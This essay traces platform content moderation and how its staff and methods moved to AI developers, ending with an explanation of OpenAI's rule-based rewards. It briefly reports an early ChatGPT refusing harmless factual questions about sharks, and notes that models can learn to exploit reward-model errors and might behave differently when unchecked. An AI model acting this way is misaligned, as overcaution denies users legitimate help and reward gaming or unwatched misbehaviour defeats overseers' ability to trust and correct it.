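Facebook gave many other prominent users a less public form of protection through a program called cross-check. Facebook usually removed an ordinary user's post as soon as it identified the post as breaking the rules. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it. These reviewers could apply exceptions and context-specific rules that Facebook seldom applied to ordinary users' posts, so the post was more likely to stay up permanently.

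Outsiders knew that Facebook's cross-check program existed but not how large it was. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described it using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* says it shielded "millions" of users, and the Journal reported at least 5.8 million in 2020. In a 2019 internal review quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, reviewers called the favoritism "not publicly defensible" and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

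Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) defended cross-check as a guard against removing posts by mistake. This is a serious argument because of the number of posts involved. Meta (which took that name in October 2021) told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes. Some of those would silence a newspaper or a head of government during a crisis.

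In December 2022 the Board accepted that Meta needed some way to catch such mistakes but found that the company had built the program mainly to serve business interests. Meta had clear criteria for listing government leaders and business partners, but not for listing journalists and human-rights groups. It took more than five days on average to decide a case, and the post stayed up while it was spreading fastest. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. This is the most damaging finding, because without that comparison nobody could tell whether the extra review was correcting errors or just letting favored users break the rules.

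Meta's cross-check program gave posts by listed users extra review before they could be removed. Politicians did not have to ask for this protection, because Meta gave it in advance to the people whose complaints it had most reason to fear. The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about the program, including that Meta publish the criteria for the lists, mark the accounts of protected politicians and business partners, and hide the most harmful posts during review. Meta renamed its main list-based review in April 2024, so some version of the program was still running then.

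### Jawboning and *Murthy v. Missouri*

In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from banning most speech, but a private company may delete it. An official who persuades a platform to remove a post can therefore get speech taken down that the government could not ban. Republicans accused the Biden administration of doing this from 2021 on, especially with posts about COVID-19 vaccines. White House officials had repeatedly complained to Facebook and Twitter, privately and publicly, while also discussing changes to the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

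In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the White House had repeatedly pressed Facebook to remove COVID-19 content, including jokes. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly, but he also wrote that the decisions had been the company's own. The White House answered that it had encouraged responsible action during a deadly pandemic and left companies to make independent choices. That reply is harder to reconcile with an internal email exchange from July 2021, after Facebook had dropped its written rule against claims that the virus was man-made. Clegg asked why the company had been removing those claims, and a colleague answered that the administration and others had been pressing it to do more.

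Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and lower courts ordered several agencies to stop coercing platforms or significantly encouraging them to remove lawful speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that an injunction would likely prevent. To stop future pressure, they had to show that a particular official would probably cause a particular platform to restrict their posts again. The majority thought the link between the officials and the restrictions was too weak because platforms had their own reasons for moderating, often used their own judgment, and had begun restricting some of these users before the officials contacted the platforms.

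The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenters thought that one of the users had standing and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech. But users can hardly prove the link the Court required, because a platform seldom tells them whether an official asked it to remove their post.

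Republicans also pressured the companies and people who studied them. In 2020, after Twitter added a fact check to Trump's post about mail-in voting, he issued an executive order that condemned "selective censorship" and told agencies to review platforms' restrictions on speech. A House subcommittee later subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a program that studied disinformation. The observatory lost its funding and leadership under investigations and lawsuits, and Stanford wound it down, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made it US policy to end "censorship", by which he meant the previous administration's efforts against misinformation.

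### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta replaced fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users and rewrote its rules on hate speech. Schneider (2025) compared the old and new rules in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms.

| Subject | Before | After |
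|---|---|---|
| Name of the section | "Hate speech" | "Hateful conduct" |
| Reason for the ban | Hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" | Sentence deleted |
| Mental illness | No stated permission | Users may make "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Jobs | No stated permission | Users may argue for "gender-based limitations of military, law enforcement, and teaching jobs" |
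| Comparisons with objects | Ban covered "women as household objects or property or objects in general" and "Black people as farm equipment" | Examples deleted |
| Filth | Ban covered comparisons with dirt or grime and saying that a group "has bad hygiene" | Examples deleted |
| Single-sex spaces | Ban covered calls to exclude people by sex or gender from restrooms, sports leagues and similar places | Ban deleted |

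Schneider treats every deletion as a new permission. This is clearly right for single-sex spaces, where the new text explicitly allows insulting or exclusionary language in political and religious discussion. It is less certain for the comparison of black people with farm equipment, because Meta still banned slurs and "harmful stereotypes historically linked to intimidation" (Fortune, 2025). A moderator would need the internal instructions to know which rule applied.

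Zuckerberg said Meta's restrictions on immigration and gender had become "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and called the election a "cultural tipping point" toward speech. Kaplan, by then Meta's head of global affairs, said people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Supporters of loosening the restrictions have a good case on single-sex spaces. Legislatures were voting on who may play in women's sports, and a platform that bans one side of such a debate is taking part in it. Simpler rules should also help moderators. The old rules distinguished between "filthy" and "filth", which few people outside Facebook would have defended.

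These arguments don't explain why the new rules let users call people mentally ill on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. The old rules protected both religion and sexual orientation. Gay and transgender users now lose a protection that religious believers keep, and a rule meant only to protect political argument would not have needed to single out these groups.

EFF had long complained that Meta removed too much LGBTQ+ speech and political dissent, and it first hoped that the announcement would address this. It withdrew that response after seeing the changes to the hateful-conduct policy, and said that relying on what was essentially a marketing video had been a mistake. Sharma (2025) argued in *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups* that the changes breached Meta's duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. Meta had partly anticipated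 legal trouble in Europe, where several of the newly permitted kinds of speech are illegal in most countries, and added a link for requesting removals on legal grounds.

No published document shows Trump asking for these changes. But he had threatened Zuckerberg in the past, and when reporters asked him that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably". Zuckerberg had visited him at Mar-a-Lago, and Meta had given $1 million to the inauguration fund. Nu Wexler, a former spokesman, said Meta had made quiet concessions during Trump's first term and was now "leaning into those changes much harder".

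### The profession's silence and the visa restrictions

Meta employees were angry about the company's hate speech update, according to *Meta staffers reportedly furious after Mark Zuckerberg's hate speech update* (Pringle, 2025). Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), written from the profession's annual conference in July, complained that no leader in trust and safety had objected on the record in the six months since the update. Charlotte Willner, who now runs TSPA, told the conference audience that norms and institutions had proved more fragile than anyone had imagined, but she didn't name a company. Most sessions covered practical matters such as age checks and deepfakes.

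Workers said they kept quiet because they feared for their safety and their jobs, and some had never expected much of their employers. Many also said their daily work had hardly changed, because new laws had made child safety a priority. Colleagues from countries where governments had always pressured platforms were less shocked than the Americans and told them, in effect, that such pressure was familiar.

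In December 2025 the US government began to target trust-and-safety workers themselves. A visa policy announced in May had targeted foreign officials who censored protected expression in the United States, and the State Department had first used it against Brazilian judges. A December cable extended the policy to applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Consular officers were to search résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or trust and safety, and to "pursue a finding that the applicant is ineligible".

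On December 23 Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States for having "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms". One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk, the owner of X, that the platform would face penalties if it didn't curb illegal content. The other four ran private groups. Imran Ahmed's group documents hate and disinformation and presses advertisers to act. Clare Melford's group published disinformation ratings of news sites. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg help victims of online abuse at the German nonprofit HateAid.

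Supporters of the policy can point to a real problem, which is that Americans have no vote on the foreign rules that may lead a platform to remove a post. The European Union had just fined X about $140 million. Critics answered that the policy reached far beyond foreign governments. Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US*, argued that a private company choosing what to carry isn't censoring anyone, and that nearly all trust-and-safety work has nothing to do with removing posts. "Nearly all" is probably too strong, but a visa officer looking for "compliance" on a résumé would catch many people who never remove anything.

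A coalition of technology researchers sued in March 2026. Some of its foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and it had suspended in-person events in the United States. On July 14 the US District Court for the District of Columbia stayed the policy, suspending it while the case continues, after finding that it probably burdened speech and association because of viewpoint. According to a summary by internetcases, the court accepted that the policy had a "legitimate core" covering foreign officials who use state power, but found that its unconstitutional applications to private researchers and advocates substantially outweighed that core. The government and the coalition then disagreed about how much the stay covered, and on November 4 the court granted the coalition's motion to clarify that the stay included a disputed paragraph, according to the docket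 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

### How pressure changes what platforms allow

An exception is the easiest concession for a company to make, since it satisfies one powerful person and leaves the rule in place for everyone else, but one exception can lead to others. Facebook's allowance for Trump later shaped its treatment of Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Narendra Modi in India, NDTV reports. People cannot learn about an unwritten exception by reading the community standards.

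Selective enforcement is even harder to detect, because each decision can have a plausible reason. In 2020 Bolsonaro wrote that indigenous people were "increasingly becoming human beings just like us". David Thiel, a Facebook security engineer, argued that this broke the rule against dehumanizing speech. Colleagues told him it didn't qualify as racism and might even be a positive remark about integration, and he resigned.

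Accusations of bias add a further difficulty. In late 2016 Kaplan opposed immediately closing dozens of pages that spread false news, because it would affect conservatives more. A year later Facebook found that conservative publishers were posting more material that broke its rules, so they would lose more readers under a planned change to the news feed. Kaplan got the change adjusted. If the rules were fair, the adjustment treated conservative publishers more leniently to get a more even result. Kaplan's defenders could reply that people in a mostly liberal company had written the rules and decided what counted as false, so the figures couldn't show whether the rules were fair.

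Rewriting a definition is the most visible method. Anyone can compare the old text with the new one, as Schneider did within days, and the change applies to all users. Facebook said that in 2015 it never seriously considered weakening the rules for everyone, but ten years later Meta did something close to that on gender and sexual orientation. This is more honest than a secret exception for one politician, because users can see what the company allows, but it exposes far more people to the abuse.

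Companies can also keep their rules but cut the staff who enforce them. Platformer describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft. Political hostility made such cuts easier, but the companies were also saving money, and nobody has separated the two causes. X stopped working with the vendor that detected child sexual abuse material for it and said it would use its own technology. NBC then found accounts advertising such material for sale in hundreds of posts an hour.

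## The people, harm categories and methods that passed from platforms to AI developers

Twitter laid off about half its staff in early November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. AI developers suddenly needed people who could write rules about harmful text, just as platforms were laying many of them off. Some of them moved to AI developers, but it is harder to establish whether they brought platform rules and methods with them. Parts of AI training also have better-documented origins in alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

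### How trust and safety became a profession

Willner's first job at Facebook, in 2008, was helping users reset their passwords, according to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Institute for Security and Technology. He and his colleagues learned to write policy by doing it. The field organized only about a decade later. TSPA opened in 2020 as an association for individual professionals and held its first annual conference, TrustCon, in 2022. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which Sullivan directs, began in 2021 as a group of companies that agreed on common practices and assessed themselves against them.

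The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) called trust and safety a "nascent" profession, about where cybersecurity had been twenty years earlier, because its practitioners still could not define "what good looks like". Very few companies, if any, had decided how much failure they would accept or how to measure it. Willner, by then at OpenAI, contributed to the report, as did Yoel Roth, who had run trust and safety at Twitter. The report also mentioned RLHF and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, as places to add guardrails, so people from platforms were evidently thinking about training methods by mid-2023.

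Trust and safety has few textbooks, so its methods spread mainly through people who change jobs, which makes borrowing hard to trace. A policy manager who defines hate speech much as a previous employer did has no reason to cite that employer, whereas a researcher who uses a published algorithm cites it. Missing citations are therefore weak evidence that an AI developer's policy did not come from a platform, and employees' job histories are more important evidence than they would be in an academic field.

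### Careers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Willner, who wrote Facebook's first long rulebook, is the clearest example of someone who moved from platforms to an AI developer. He left Facebook in 2013 and joined Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he consulted for OpenAI and then became its first head of trust and safety, a position he held when ChatGPT came out.

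Willner may also have had some part in what the models learned. In a Harvard talk, which Prithvi Iyer (2024) published as *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he recalled that the first ChatGPT wouldn't answer factual questions about sharks, and explained that "we had taught the model" to treat violence as bad. "We" could mean the company in general, so the remark doesn't prove that he wrote the annotators' instructions.

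Several others at OpenAI had earlier worked at Facebook or Meta. Josh Lawson, who leads product policy work at OpenAI, was Meta's head of electoral and emerging risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Josh Lawson*. Sarah Ryan, a member of OpenAI's product policy team, had managed product policy at Facebook, according to The Org's *Sarah Ryan*, a profile on a site that collects company staff lists. Jake Brill spent almost a decade at Facebook, where he worked on login security and anti-bullying tools, before he became OpenAI's head of product for integrity. But AI Council's *Jake Brill* describes his present work as protecting the company from financial fraud and account abuse, which is ordinary platform work and probably has little effect on how a model answers a question.

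Andrea Vallone worked more directly on training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she set up OpenAI's Model Policy research team during her three years there and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. She also co-wrote the paper by Mu and colleagues on rule-based rewards, which make a written policy part of a model's reward. In January 2026 she moved to Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of safety research.

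Her earlier work at a platform is less certain. The Org's *Andrea V* describes an OpenAI model safety employee who had been a product policy manager for integrity at Facebook. The first name, initial and job all fit Vallone, but the profile doesn't give the full surname, so I consider her Facebook role probable but not established.

Low-paid labelers also crossed between the industries. The outsourcing firm Sama employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi, and from late 2021 its Kenyan staff also labeled passages of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. Perrigo (2023) described the work in a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*. This transfer of labor and working conditions did not require policy experts to change jobs.

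### Companies that own both

At Meta, Google and xAI, rules could pass from a platform to a model without anyone changing employers. Meta runs Facebook and develops the Llama models, Google owns YouTube and develops Gemini, and xAI merged with X in 2025.

In April 2026 xAI advertised for a "Senior Analyst - Safety Operations (CSE)". In this field, CSE normally stands for child sexual exploitation. The advertisement, *Senior Analyst* (2026), offered $43.75 to $62.50 an hour plus equity. Any platform's operations department could use the same job title, but the advertisement doesn't show where the successful applicant had worked before.

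A company that owns both a platform and an AI developer can reuse the platform's rules, but common ownership doesn't prove that it did. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), by Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, treats trust and safety and "responsible AI" as separate fields that complement each other. Responsible AI staff work on a model before release, for example by improving its training data, while trust-and-safety staff have historically dealt with harm after it happened. It also describes many of the jobs in the two fields as similar.

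### Extremism

Violent extremism would be a natural subject for AI developers to hand to former platform specialists. Platforms had spent years building shared defenses against it, mainly a database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognize a file another company has already identified. Kelley and colleagues report that by early 2024 this database held over 2.3 million hashes covering about 408,000 images, videos and texts. Hashes work well on copies of a known video but are little use against text that a chatbot has just generated for one person.

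AI developers did take over some of the platforms' outside partners. In November 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). France's president and New Zealand's prime minister had started this alliance of governments and companies after a terrorist livestreamed the murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in 2019. Its foundation has since tested 11 chatbots on whether they might help to radicalize a user who brings them a grievance, as Jankowicz (2026) describes in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

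Reports from 2026 that AI companies were bringing in help on extremism mostly concern ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired it to direct users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder to crisis support. Its founder, a former youth worker, told the Reuters reporter Kaye that the company was exploring whether to cover violent extremism too and was discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call. In April, Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) described the extremism tool as still in development. These reports do not show AI developers recruiting the platforms' extremism teams.

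### Which harm categories recur

The standards Facebook published in 2018 can be compared with two later lists of harm categories from AI developers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives OpenAI's list and describes how the company built a classifier for harmful text. The third version of Meta's Llama Guard (2024), a model that checks requests to other models and their answers, follows a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

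| Subject | Facebook, 2018 | OpenAI, 2022 | Llama Guard 3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate speech | Hateful content | Hate |
| Sexual material | Adult nudity and sexual activity | Sexual content | Sexual content |
| Sexual abuse of children | Child nudity and sexual exploitation | Subcategory of sexual content | Child sexual exploitation |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-injury | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
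| Violence | Credible violence, graphic violence | Violence | Violent crimes |
| Harassment | Bullying, harassment | Harassment | No separate category |
| Privacy | Privacy violations | None | Privacy |
| Copying | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property |
| Spam and false identity | Spam, misrepresentation | None | No separate category |
| Professional advice | None | None | Specialized advice |
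| Weapons of mass destruction | No separate category | None | Indiscriminate weapons |

All five of OpenAI's main categories have a counterpart at Facebook. This overlap is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because two teams could easily write the same five headings independently. Almost any company that accepts text from the public will soon encounter sexual content, hate and threats, and the law in most countries covers sexual images of children.

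The details within each harm category are better evidence of platform influence than the category headings. The documentation for OpenAI's moderation tool defines hate by a list of traits that includes caste, and it classifies hateful content aimed at a "non-protected" group, such as chess players, as harassment. Facebook's 2018 standards also listed caste, and its moderators had been separating protected from unprotected groups for years. Very few people would think to ask whether chess players are a protected group unless they had already seen a hate speech policy. However, YouTube used a similar list, and all three companies could have taken the idea of a protected trait from discrimination law. The wording suggests that platform policy in general influenced OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Facebook was the source.

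Some platform categories, such as spam and fake accounts, had no obvious use in a list for checking a model's text because they mostly concern how people behave across many posts. Specialized advice, by contrast, was a new concern. Facebook had little reason to ask whether a user who gave medical advice was qualified, but when a chatbot gives the advice, its developer has to worry about who will rely on it. Vallone's last research subject at OpenAI was also new. She studied how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence on it. Facebook had rules about suicidal posts, but it wasn't conversing with the users who wrote them.

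### Weapons and the idea of uplift

AI developers' rules on weapons instructions also had a precedent on social media. Facebook banned instructions for making explosives unless the purpose was clearly non-violent. AI developers added a concern with uplift, or how much a model's help improves a person's chance of succeeding. A post with a recipe gives every reader the same text, but a model can answer follow-up questions and work out why a first attempt failed. Developers therefore have to find out what the model can do as well as set rules for what it may say.

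Meta tested Llama 2 for weapons risks separately from other harms. According to Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), testers tried to get harmful answers on criminal planning, human trafficking, sexually explicit content and unqualified health or financial advice. Meta also tested whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the weapons findings marginal and said it had mitigated them. Platform policy teams would have been familiar with most of the first group of topics, but they rarely had the knowledge that the weapons tests required.

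Developers have since gone outside the profession for that knowledge. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that Anthropic had advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" to help train Claude. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found OpenAI offering $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. At full-time hours, the xAI analyst's job would pay roughly $91,000 to $130,000. "Policy manager" is a platform job title, but these jobs draw on expertise from weapons control and the laboratory sciences.

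### Willner's argument that moderation and alignment are the same task

In the talk that Iyer published, Willner said that current ways of steering models have "a lot of shared DNA" with content moderation. He starts by distinguishing values, which determine what the rules should be, from classification, which determines whether a particular item fits them. People argue about values because everyone has some, but Willner thinks moderation usually fails at classification.

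He gave several reasons why people are bad at it. Moderators can't use a hundred-page policy while making a thousand decisions a day, so five or six pages is about the practical limit. They read the rules, form a rough idea of them, and work from that idea until a manager corrects them. Many leave within a year. Language is also vague in ways that training can't fix. Calling someone an elephant, for example, might mean they are old, fat, wise or a Republican. Even a dozen Facebook employees with a year's experience disagreed more often than not about which images to report as child sexual abuse.

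Moderation methods carry over to AI with little change. "It's all the same stuff," Willner said. In RLHF, people judge which answers the developer wants more of, and in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does. If the judges misread the policy, the model learns their mistake. Filters that check a user's request or a model's answer are a direct form of moderation.

I find this convincing about the labeling but less so about what happens afterward. In the shark example, annotators probably never marked a fact about sharks as a violation. More likely, they reasonably rejected descriptions of violence, and training extended that lesson to dangerous animals. The trained model is therefore closer to a platform's automated classifiers than to its moderators. Willner described those classifiers as copying the results of human decisions without following the rules themselves.

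Reinforcement learning also trains a model to give answers that score well only because the reward model, which is built from the labels, is wrong. Users look for loopholes in platform rules too, but the platform doesn't train them to do it. Classifying answers also can't show whether a model that gives acceptable ones would behave differently when nobody was checking, which is one of the main worries in alignment research.

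### Using GPT-4 to apply a written policy

OpenAI offers the best evidence that a platform method moved into an AI company. When its staff got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, Willner, who used to write Facebook's rules, and a couple of engineers tried to make the model moderate content by reading a policy and following it. Willner used his own decisions as the standard of correctness, and he said the model matched them more than 90% of the time within a week or two.

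OpenAI described a fuller version a year later in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), by Weng, Goel and Vallone. The procedure runs in a loop:

1. A policy expert writes a policy and labels a small set of examples by hand.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the expert's answers.
3. The expert looks at the disagreements and asks GPT-4 to explain its labels.
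4. The expert rewrites whatever wording caused the confusion, and the loop starts again.

Once the labels agree well enough, OpenAI can use them to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. According to the company, a policy change that used to take months could take hours. Willner had called the old way of drafting policy "basically astrology", because a writer had to guess how moderators would react to new wording and then wait for retraining to find out.

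Facebook had used much the same method, but more slowly and with people, as with the kissing pictures in Hyderabad. OpenAI can use its version to find vague instructions in a policy before the policy takes effect.

Vallone and Weng later co-wrote "Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety", so experience with moderation probably informed it. But the paper also discusses earlier work from DeepMind and Anthropic that has a different history.

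### The lineage from alignment research

The main method for training a model on human preferences began in work unrelated to harmful content. In one experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in under an hour, were enough to train the robot to do a backflip. The person had no content policy to apply. Leike now manages Vallone at Anthropic.

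Researchers later added written rules to this method. For Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats, hateful remarks and pretending to be human. They asked participants to try to make Sparrow break one rule at a time. They used the answers to train a model to predict violations, and its predictions became part of Sparrow's reward. DeepMind based the rules on research into the harms of language models and on advice from experts. It kept the rules separate because people judge narrow questions more reliably than broad ones, which Facebook had already learned with its moderators. Anyone who runs a labeling project is likely to learn this, so the similarity isn't much evidence that DeepMind borrowed the idea.

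Anthropic began further from Facebook's approach. When Bai and colleagues trained an early assistant to be helpful and harmless in 2022, they mostly let crowdworkers decide what those words meant. In December of that year, *Constitutional AI* replaced the human judgments of harm with a model's. The model criticized and revised its own answers using short written principles. Then it compared pairs of answers against those principles, and its choices trained a reward model. The researchers said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

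Anthropic published a longer set of principles in 2023 and named its sources. *Claude's Constitution* listed the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, DeepMind's Sparrow rules and "trust and safety best practices". It also drew some principles from Apple's terms of service to cover issues such as online impersonation and data privacy, which the 1948 declaration did not have to address. Apple isn't a social media company, but Anthropic was stating in print that platform rules had helped shape a text it used for training. This is the strongest documentary evidence on the AI side that developers' policies descended from platform rules, even though Anthropic's method owes the least to moderation.

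The dates don't show which line AI graders came from. Willner's trials with GPT-4 started in August 2022, and Anthropic published its constitutional method four months later, after work that must have overlapped with his trials. The two groups probably realized at about the same time that a language model could judge text against written rules.

The evidence suggests that AI developers took their training procedure from alignment research and a good part of their policy writing from platforms. The evidence for platform influence on policy writing is strong for OpenAI, based on its staff's careers and its moderation work with GPT-4. For Anthropic, it consists mainly of the sources of the 2023 constitution and the arrival of Vallone, who joined long after the company had settled on its methods. For Google and xAI, there is little evidence beyond common ownership with platforms. Nobody has shown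 that a developer copied Facebook's enforcement guidelines into a policy for setting rewards.

### Do the two communities talk?

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on trust and safety at TikTok and later joined a French AI safety center, complained in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that the two fields' conversations "often happen in parallel". She wanted AI developers to learn from platforms' mistakes, such as adding safety measures after launch and disclosing problems only after leaks. Platforms had also taken years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist content. She accepted that advanced AI raises new technical problems and that Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside specialists on their safety teams.

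Sullivan had a similar impression of the teams inside AI companies, and the careers at OpenAI don't contradict it, but there are exceptions. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*, by Yang and Crosier Samuel, describes the week that Harvard's AI safety course gave to content policy. The students read about Facebook's contract moderators and the mistakes that each new platform repeats. Ziad Reslan, from OpenAI's product policy team, then took them through the history of moderation. Afterward they tried to write rules for AI-generated images, and all of their drafts had loopholes.

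Reslan's class also discussed where the comparison fails. People expect Facebook to moderate what they share but don't expect Google Docs to stop them from typing something harmful in private. A chatbot falls in between, because the conversation feels private but the company's system writes the replies.

Critics on the right believe the communities are already far too close. In September 2026 David Sacks, an investor who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, attacked a plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. His post, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026), described the evaluators as a new layer of censors. Three days later, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, argued that some AI safety experts were "regulatory migrants" from work against disinformation. The group's summary mentions one researcher with that background.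 Its other main example is METR, an organization that tests AI models. The group objects to the METR chief executive's views on immigration and to a partnership with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets much of its money from the US government. Neither objection concerns a career in trust and safety. Willner and Vallone would have been much better examples, but they worked on what models may say, while METR mainly tests what models can do.

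## OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In 2024 Mu and colleagues published the clearest account so far of how a company turns a harm policy into a training reward. In their method, rule-based rewards, researchers describe a good answer, and a language model scores answers against that description during training. OpenAI has used the method since launching GPT-4.

OpenAI's researchers wanted more control than Anthropic's constitutional method gave them. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm, and the researchers wanted to specify which requests their models should refuse and in what tone. Annotators could follow such detailed instructions, but collecting their labels took time and money.

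### From a policy to yes-or-no statements

The method starts with a content policy and a behavior policy. In the paper's example, the model should comply with a request for a story in which a character dies by suicide. If someone says they want to die or asks for a suicide method, the model should give a soft refusal that acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, without providing a method. It should answer a request for malware with a hard refusal, which is only a short apology and a statement that it can't help.

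The researchers then broke these descriptions into 21 propositions, each either true or false of an answer. One is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user's morals. Willner had done something similar at Facebook when he turned reasons into features that a moderator could see, such as orange hats. OpenAI's researchers did it because they had noticed that language models were more accurate when answering one narrow question than when rating an answer against a whole policy.

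Each response type has its own rules about the propositions. These are some of them:

| Proposition | In a hard refusal | In a soft refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Short apology | Required | Not used |
| Apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state | Not used | Required |
| Content beyond a brief refusal | Must be absent | Not used |
| Encouragement to get professional help | Undesired | Required |
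| Links or other resources | Not used | Preferably absent |
| Judgmental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed |

The grader is a language model that receives the conversation, a description of the policy and one proposition, with instructions to reply only yes or no. OpenAI uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes" instead of the reply itself, so a doubtful case might count as 0.6 rather than 1. OpenAI chose a grader trained only to be helpful, without safety training, because it was more precise at labeling disallowed content.

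### The formula and a worked example

The reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c).

R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI trained only on annotators' judgments of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature, usually the grader's probability that one proposition is true. Each wᵢ is a weight that sets how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The sum of the weighted features is the rule-based reward. OpenAI used between 18 and 23 features for each response type, but three are enough to show how the formula works.

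Suppose a user writes that they have been very sad and want to end it all. During training, the model produces three answers. In the warm answer, the model says it is sorry the user feels this way and encourages them to talk to someone. In the curt answer, it says only that it is sorry and can't help. In the dangerous answer, it describes a method of suicide. All the numbers in this example are invented.

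| | Warm answer | Curt answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score (R_rm) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of an empathetic apology | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of content beyond a brief refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of disallowed content | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| **Total reward under the soft-refusal weights** | **2.8** | **0.7** | **−1.9** |
| **Total reward under the hard-refusal weights** | **−0.8** | **0.3** | **−3.9** |

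The reward model on its own scores the dangerous answer higher, because it was trained only to reward helpfulness. When OpenAI tested its helpful-only reward model on requests that called for a hard refusal, the scores did not separate perfect refusals from answers with disallowed content.

The policy requires a soft refusal here. If the soft-refusal weights are +2 for an empathetic apology, 0 for extra content and −4 for disallowed content, the warm answer scores 1.0 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, the curt answer 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the dangerous answer 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −1.9. Because the warm answer scores highest, training makes warm answers more likely.

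Now suppose the company decides that messages like this should get a hard refusal. Let the hard-refusal weights be 0 for an empathetic apology, −2 for extra content and −4 for disallowed content. The warm answer drops to 1.0 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, because everything kind in it counts as extra content. The curt answer gets 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 and is now the best of the three. The company changed one entry in its behavior policy, while the answers and the grader's probabilities stayed the same and no annotator labeled anything.

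The model still needs more training before users see any difference. If the new policy depends on a proposition the grader has never evaluated, researchers also have to write a prompt for it and check the grader's output against hand-labeled examples.

### How OpenAI sets the weights

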